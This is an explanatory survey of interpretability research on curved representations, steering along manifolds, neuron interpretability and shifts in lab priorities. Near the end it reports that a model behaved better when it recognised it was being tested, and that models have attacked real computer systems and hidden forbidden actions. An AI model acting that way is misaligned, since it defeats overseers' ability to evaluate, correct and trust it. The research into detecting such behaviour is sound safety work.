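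*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a design that keeps the sum. The design groups latents into blocks and limits the number of active blocks, regardless of how many latents each block uses. An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty favours a separate latent for each weekday, but here one block of two latents can represent the whole plane of the circle while counting as one active block. A second penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need.

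The paper proves that, under its assumptions, one block can represent a multi-dimensional feature and that every best solution recovers the feature's subspace. This goes further than Bhalla and colleagues' theorem, which assumed that the right latents already existed. But recovering the subspace doesn't identify the manifold inside it. Researchers could find a block that contains the weekday plane and still not know that the points form a circle. Blocks could also combine features that have little to do with each other. If "snow" and "gifts" often occurred together, putting both in one block would use one active unit instead of two. Researchers would then need something like Engels and colleagues' separability test to tell the resulting flat patch from a genuine two-dimensional feature.

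Other designs change how latents respond to activations. In 2025, Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders to find manifolds. A bilinear function multiplies weighted sums together, so it can calculate x² + y², which a single weighted sum can't. This value is the same everywhere on a circle centred on zero. The matching-pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* keep ordinary directions but choose latents one at a time, much as the idealised decoder in the subspace recovery theorem does. Bhalla and colleagues describe these SAEs as a way to learn hierarchies of concepts, which is a different goal from keeping the parts of a curve together.

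The searches by Engels et al., Bhalla et al. and Shafran et al. each covered only a few layers, in models with at most seven or eight billion parameters. Bhalla et al. searched one layer and took their groups from one SAE.

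## Changing the geometry to test whether models use it

Finding a manifold, with or without labels, does not show that the model uses its shape. Karkada and colleagues derived circles and ripples from how often words appear near each other, so a model might arrange the months in a circle because its training texts follow the seasons, even if no later layer depends on the arrangement. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* describes a small attention model that outputs the largest number seen so far. The model learned to place the numbers on a curve, although a straight line that misses the origin would have been enough. A similar curve appeared even after the researchers changed the output step so that a ray from the origin would also have worked.

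*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* swaps character counts, and Modell steers release years. Interventions like these show that a representation affects the output, but not whether the shape of the curve between its points matters. To test that, researchers have to place activations between two values and compare points on the curve with points off it.

### Across the circle or round it

Steering usually adds a multiple of one fixed vector to an activation, which moves it in a straight line. Suppose a model represents two values on a circle at (1, 0) and (0, 1), 90° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, while the midpoint of the arc is (0.71, 0.71), with length 1. Both midpoints point in the direction of the same intermediate value, but the one on the straight line represents it at only 71% of its normal strength.

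The loss is greater for values that are further apart. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart on the weekday circle, and the midpoint of the line between them has length 0.22. The line between opposite points passes through zero, where the plane contains no information about the value.

A straight push therefore changes both angle and length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven language models, using the length of the whole activation. They found that the models represent concepts mainly by angle, but that length still affects how stable steering is and how steering changes later computation.

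Other curves cause a different problem. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the helix

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

A concept can be hard to steer along a fixed direction even when it is easy to read along that direction. Here, a linear readout can recover t exactly from the first coordinate. But if a researcher pushes the activation along that coordinate from t = 0 to t = π, it moves from (0, 1, 0) to (3.14, 1, 0), while the model's point for π is (3.14, −1, 0). The first coordinate then matches the new value of t, but the other two still match the old one.

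### Steering through the days of the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, and they drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. When the right answer is Friday, for example, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for weekdays also form a loop.

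They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on a path from one answer to another. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more probable than any day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues added up the distances from the outputs to the curve of natural outputs. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives these totals and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

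| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far. Both kinds of path start and end at the same activations, so this measures how natural the outputs are along the way, not whether steering reaches its target.

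Part of the gain comes from the design of the test, because a curve from Monday to Thursday that passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday will make the model answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along the way. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the curve there represents the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model worked the answer out. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered outputs directly, and list steering intermediate quantities as future work.

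Their reverse test is more informative. They started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve fairly well for weekdays, months and letters (R² of 0.75 to 0.78) and less well for ages (0.47). For straight lines, R² was between 0.23 and 0.42. They searched only 32 dimensions of the subspace where they had fitted the curve, so they could not have found a very different path outside those dimensions.

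Another experiment tested whether the shapes come only from word statistics in the training text. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, so the model could not have learned the layout from that text. They then gave the model a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of words. The model's activations for the words came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions up or down the grid and hardly changed their horizontal position.

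The researchers also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path, the predicted frame showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill. These frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation the researchers report for this network, because they calculated the network's "output" probabilities from the same activations.

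Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four language tasks without labelled averages or a shape chosen in advance. They trained an encoder in which the distance between two activations matches the difference between their outputs, and steered along the shortest paths under that distance. These paths strayed from natural outputs 12 times less than the baselines for weekdays and 2.4 times less for months. The baselines included the curve through the averages. The paths did worse for letters and ages. If another path produces more natural outputs than the fitted curve, the curve's success can't show that the model uses exactly that shape.

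### A side effect on the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a test in which steering along a straight line causes an unintended change. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve.

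They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. One method added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean as intended but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. The paper shows the improvement in plots but doesn't give a single number for it. An independent reproduction with the same model found the same contrast.

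The widening makes sense if the model treats a halfway activation as uncertainty between the two ends. An even mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224.

The model can pass through such wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The curve with a constant spread is therefore better for changing only the mean, but the model doesn't follow it when it changes its own estimate.

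### Steering between personas

Personalities, unlike days and numbers, have no known order. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, collected average activations from three models with seven or eight billion parameters for about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two personas through this network, smoothed the route, and steered the model along it. At each of ten points on the route, the model produced at least 20 turns of dialogue.

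For the 50 pairs whose routes bent most, the responses at each point were more consistent with each other under curved steering (average similarity of 0.66 to 0.72 across the three models) than under straight steering (0.53 to 0.58). For the 50 pairs with the straightest routes, the methods did about equally well. Human raters scored the dialogues' naturalness at 3.82 out of 5 for curved steering and 3.41 for straight steering.

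Most of the gain seems to come from staying close to activations that the model actually produces, and a smooth surface adds less. In their comparisons, steering along a circular arc around zero, which avoids the loss of length in the chord example, scored only 0.56 to 0.60. Stepping from one real persona to the next without smoothing the route scored 0.65 to 0.67.

### Editing one part of a curve

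Straight steering does not always fail on a curved representation. It worked for the number comparisons that Hindupur and colleagues studied in Qwen2.5 7B.

*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* shows how such a test can work in a small attention model. One direction accounts for 70% of the variance in the model's number embeddings, and position along it rises almost steadily with the number. The researchers gave a number in a sequence the position of a larger number along this direction and left the rest of its embedding unchanged. At 40% of the relevant places, the model kept treating the edited number as the maximum after a bigger one had appeared, but it almost never output the larger number used for the edit. When the researchers instead kept the number's position along this direction and replaced the rest of its embedding with the larger number's,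 the model output the larger number at 92% of the relevant places and rarely changed how long it treated the edited number as the maximum.

Both edits moved the activation off the curve, and both had a selective effect. A poor result from straight steering is therefore evidence that a particular computation depends on the curve, but a good result doesn't show that the curve is useless to the model, because another computation may use it.

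### Imposing a helix during training

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by giving a model a shape while it learns and checking whether it learns faster. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, did this for addition with a number helix like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported, using circles with periods such as 10 and 100. They trained models to minimise

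language-modelling loss + λ × (1 − similarity to the target).

The similarity measures how closely the relationships among the numbers' activations match those among the points on the helix. It is 1 when the two shapes match apart from a shift, a rotation or a change of overall size. The extra term does not involve the answers to addition problems.

The smallest model had 53 million parameters and trained on 300 million tokens, 2% of them arithmetic. The helix raised its accuracy on unseen addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. With more arithmetic in the training data, the helix raised this average by 23 to 36 percentage points at each of nine model sizes up to 1.07 billion parameters. Learning earlier raises the average, so these figures overstate the difference at the end of training. When the smallest models trained on four times as many tokens, those without the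 helix also learned to add, and the gap in average accuracy shrank to 16.5 points.

A shuffled helix, with the same points assigned to the wrong numbers, gave no gain in the 2% setting and lowered accuracy by 24 points in the version with more arithmetic. So the benefit depends on each number being at the right point. It also depends on the operation. On a circle with a period of 10, adding 3 always moves a number 108° around the circle, but multiplying by 3 moves 2 by 144° and 4 by 288°. When Hong and colleagues trained one model on several operations, the helix raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on addition and subtraction and lowered it by 11 to 12 points on multiplication.

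They also fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 7,000 addition problems. With the helix, the model reached 90% accuracy about five times faster and ended at almost 100%. Without it, the model ended at about 95%, even after three times as many passes through the data.

These experiments show that a suitable geometry helps a model learn to add, but they don't show that large models find that geometry unaided or need that particular one. A target with one circle for each digit worked almost as well as the helix. When the researchers changed the tokenizer so that every digit was a separate token, the helix helped little, probably because the model no longer had to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. In fine-tuning with hand-made shapes for 36 kinds of concept, only numbers and months benefited reliably from a shape that did not already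 encode the answers.

The paper also reports that in ordinary training, OLMo-2-7B's geometry for numbers, months and similar concepts reached half its final strength within 21 billion tokens. The ability to answer questions such as "three months after March" took 84 or 630 billion, depending on the concept. This order fits the idea that the shape first arises from the data and the model learns to use it later. Trained models seem to use it for addition, because accuracy collapsed when a number was given the helix coordinates of a different number, though moving activations onto a perfect helix after training never helped.

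Todd and colleagues found a similar gap between training towards a shape and inserting it when they applied the method they had used for line breaks to questions about months, with circles as the target. Training raised accuracy on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than ordinary training on the answers did. But copying the improved positions on the circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace had the same effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the gain. As with line breaks, an improvement after training towards a shape does not prove that the shape caused it.

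### What later layers do with a latent

Representations can look alike and still have different effects because later layers use them differently. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers describe two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, that both respond to the word "green" and to similar texts. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent mostly feeds later latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

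The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to be that one. They scored the right latent's rank from 0 (always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each latent, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the later latents that each one feeds improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output words that each one promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the texts that activate a latent may not be enough to judge what it does.

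### Known concepts and short answers

In nearly all the manifold experiments, the researchers chose the concept beforehand and knew how its values relate to one another. Wurgaft and colleagues had to know that Sunday comes before Monday to join the ends of their curve. Oozeer and colleagues did not use that knowledge but still supplied the list of seven days.

The models were also small or mid-sized. The steering experiments on curves used open models with at most eight billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained their own models on at most 23 tokens per parameter, compared with hundreds or thousands for current large models. They don't know whether the gains would persist with that much training.

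Except in the persona dialogues, the steering experiments measured a single predicted token or frame. For weekdays, that token directly expresses the concept, so the researchers could compare the shapes of the outputs and the activations. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as harder cases. A sycophantic answer spans many sentences, and there is no agreed list of degrees of sycophancy to draw a curve through.

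## Evidence from neurons, and doubts about the feature picture

Researchers turned to directions and manifolds partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things and seemed impossible to understand. In 2026, several researchers went back to neurons and found them easier to understand than expected. If they are right, features are hard to find partly because researchers have been searching for them in the artificial units of SAEs.

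### What a neuron does

The neurons of a transformer are in its MLPs, which follow the attention heads in each layer. In most current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream x and combines them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream. The weights g and u determine when the neuron is active, and w is a fixed direction. The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum acts as a gate. When the gate is open, a can be positive or negative, so the neuron moves the stream along w or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

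### Rereading the cat and car neuron

The most famous confusing neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah helped to make it famous in a 2020 paper, which also described a circuit that seemed to store a car feature in a set of dog neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field had misread both examples.

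Cammarata now thinks the first neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and cars have in common. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, foxes' faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round objects reduce its activation. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating images that activated them as strongly as possible. The training data contained so many dogs that these images tended to fill with dogs, whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata also found that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car feature was supposedly hidden, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

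InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones. In an extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata reduced a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model. All ten were interpretable, and one covered curves that ten separate detectors had previously divided by angle.

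The ten neurons contradict a simple version of superposition, in which a network combines unrelated features whenever it runs out of dimensions. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues contradict it too. They used superposition only when features were sparse, and when dimensions were very scarce they merged features that tended to occur together. Curves are common in photographs and often occur together, so the theory might well have predicted the result for the ten neurons.

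### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata has also studied language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

He compares these figures with those from a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

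Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to inputs similar to the ones it already detects, and then to inputs similar to those. One neuron detected "iy" at first, then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Chains like this make the 90% hard to judge, because a determined reader can connect almost any two things in a few steps. Watching neurons grow during training, as Cammarata did, helps guard against invented connections. A control like the nonsense categories that Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used would also help. A researcher could mix the texts that activate two unrelated neurons, give the mixture to the same auditor and count how often it reports a single job.

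Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on thresholds. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, so counting weak activations gives it more jobs. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

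### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about what counts as one job. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%.

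They then traced what activated each neuron and which later parts of the model used its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others. Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in words. Using only a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations from token to token. Replacing the neuron's activity with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

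The detection test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. An accurate description such as "cats or cars" could pass all these tests, so they show that short descriptions are useful, but not that each neuron represents one concept. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Other work supports the idea that a few neurons carry out most of a computation. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace computations through a model.

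*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep when each was allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
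|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for a nearly complete account of how the model predicts one token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, such an account would still involve 286,000 neurons in the largest model. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer.

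inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. When they include it, the Qwen model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons compete for places together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each expert received similar tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The team has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

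### What neurons add to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They addressed three common objections to neurons: that one neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that a model's representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

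Shone and Dunlap interpreted a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. As Anthropic explains, the lens averages the effects of small changes in the activations over many positions in text, which gives one linear map for each layer. They could apply this map to the direction a neuron adds and see which words that direction corresponds to.

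One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, did not mention the name.

The study reports three findings:

- A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.
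- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving outputs from one layer to another.
- They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim. A neuron that always adds "John" can still respond to many unrelated inputs, so explaining why it was active still requires finding which input caused it. The J-lens also describes outputs in words, which works better for "John" than for a small step along the curve for character counts. The second finding makes sense if layers pass information through one shared stream, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes that directions have stable meanings.

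The same researchers tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons they chose without further training generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons' output directions worked about as well as trained methods.

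### Unfamiliar text and other objections

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Others were more sceptical, as *Media Monitor* (2026) reports in a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

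*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects more specifically to the texts used in the tests. It argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has anticipated, so an explanation should predict a model's behaviour there better than reading the prompt would. The post proposes tests on random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

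This objection applies equally to manifolds, since most of the evidence for them comes from simple sentences about days, dates and numbers. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary text may omit the rare response that matters in an unusual situation. Excluding weak activations makes this omission more likely, unless the unusual input activates the neuron strongly.

### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

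*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from superposition. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the layer has no superposition, because it represents only two features in two dimensions and their directions are at right angles.

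The reverse is also possible. Suppose three neurons each detect one feature ("cat", "happy" or "question") and add that feature's direction to the two-dimensional residual stream from the earlier example. The stream then represents three features in two dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. A linear probe on the stream would make errors, even though examining the neurons individually would reveal no problem.

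Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that, roughly, well-trained language models near their full capacity use compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, share a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of those neurons added separate concepts that later layers needed, the stream would have to carry more than ten concepts per dimension.

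Cammarata may therefore be right that superposition was the wrong explanation for the cat and car neuron, while superposition remains a problem in the residual stream, which most searches for manifolds in large models examine.

Legible neurons can also produce a curve. Suppose seven neurons detect the seven days of the week, and each adds its day's position on the circle to the stream. For "midnight on Tuesday", the Tuesday and Wednesday neurons might both be active at half strength. Their outputs would then add up to

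0.5 × (0.62, 0.78) + 0.5 × (−0.22, 0.97) = (0.20, 0.88),

which is halfway between the two days in angle and only slightly inside the circle. An auditor would give each neuron a perfectly good description, such as "Tuesday", and could still miss that the seven form a circle. SAE latents that tile a manifold cause the same problem.

The six number-comparing neurons in Qwen2.5 7B are a real example of neurons that divide up a range of values. Tigges and colleagues recognise that the meaningful units might have been groups of neurons, directions or manifolds. Their results show that single neurons are more useful than many researchers thought, but a useful neuron can still be part of a larger shape.

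A list of neurons also leaves out attention heads, which build the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Whether a complete list of features exists

A network has a fixed number of neurons, so they can all be listed, but it is less clear that a complete list of features exists. The strong feature hypothesis is that such a list does exist, that its features are directions with specific functions, and that together they explain everything the network computes. Some versions add that people can understand what each feature means.

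One objection from the philosophy of mind is that a system can have a tendency it doesn't explicitly represent. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. An opponent can exploit this tendency, but no part of the program encodes it as a rule. It results from how the program searches and scores moves. Philosophers call this tacit representation. A language model that pursues a goal over many steps might likewise have no feature for that goal, in which case even a perfect search for features would not reveal the goal.

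Another objection is that a feature cannot by itself explain how a model understands a concept. If a model understands "green" by activating a green feature, something still has to give that feature its meaning. That meaning most plausibly comes from what activates the feature and how later layers use it. Anthropic's two latents for "green", for example, differed mainly in how later layers used them. This suggests studying a computation first and using it to identify the representations, instead of listing the representations first and trying to infer the computation from them.

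There may also be more than one valid list of features. Suppose a model represents animals by three attributes (size, furriness and danger), each with its own direction. Later layers can read an animal's size from one weighted sum, and might detect elephants by applying a cut-off to another, just as a cut-off detected Mondays on the circle. But the three attributes already account for the whole activation, so adding an elephant direction would count the animal twice. An SAE looks for features that add up to the model's activations, and the features the model uses therefore need not be the ones an SAE looks for.

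The strong feature hypothesis is hard to refute. If researchers find no feature for a behaviour, the feature may not exist, their method may have missed it, or people may be unable to interpret it. Defenders can also answer counterexamples such as the weekday circle by allowing features to have more than one dimension. If a true list of features exists, one might expect sufficiently wide SAEs to converge on it. They have not done so yet, but flaws in the SAEs could explain that.

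The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis does not require a complete list of directions. Researchers can use many individual directions to predict and change what models do, whether or not such directions account for everything.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a new focus on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well, with measurable tasks to check progress. They give three reasons for making the change at that time:

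- Models had become far more capable, which made new questions possible to study.
- The progress of ambitious interpretability, including their own, had disappointed them.
- Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, long chains of reasoning and models acting as agents.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable representation of any activation. In hindsight, they think they relied too much on measures of reconstruction and sparsity, because they could not say what a smaller but still substantial error meant. They had also predicted that probes built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false.

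Their disappointment is evidence that full decomposition is hard with current methods. But they write that they can't rule out success with more time and investment, and they don't call for ambitious work to stop. Their main example of the new approach still relies on a direction. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing a complete list of features, researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

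Anthropic's team also changed course. Its main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

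Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to the current needs of safety work. Researchers need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect it. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also worries that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. These needs would be just as urgent if every feature were a direction or a manifold, because researchers might still complete a decomposition too late for it to help.
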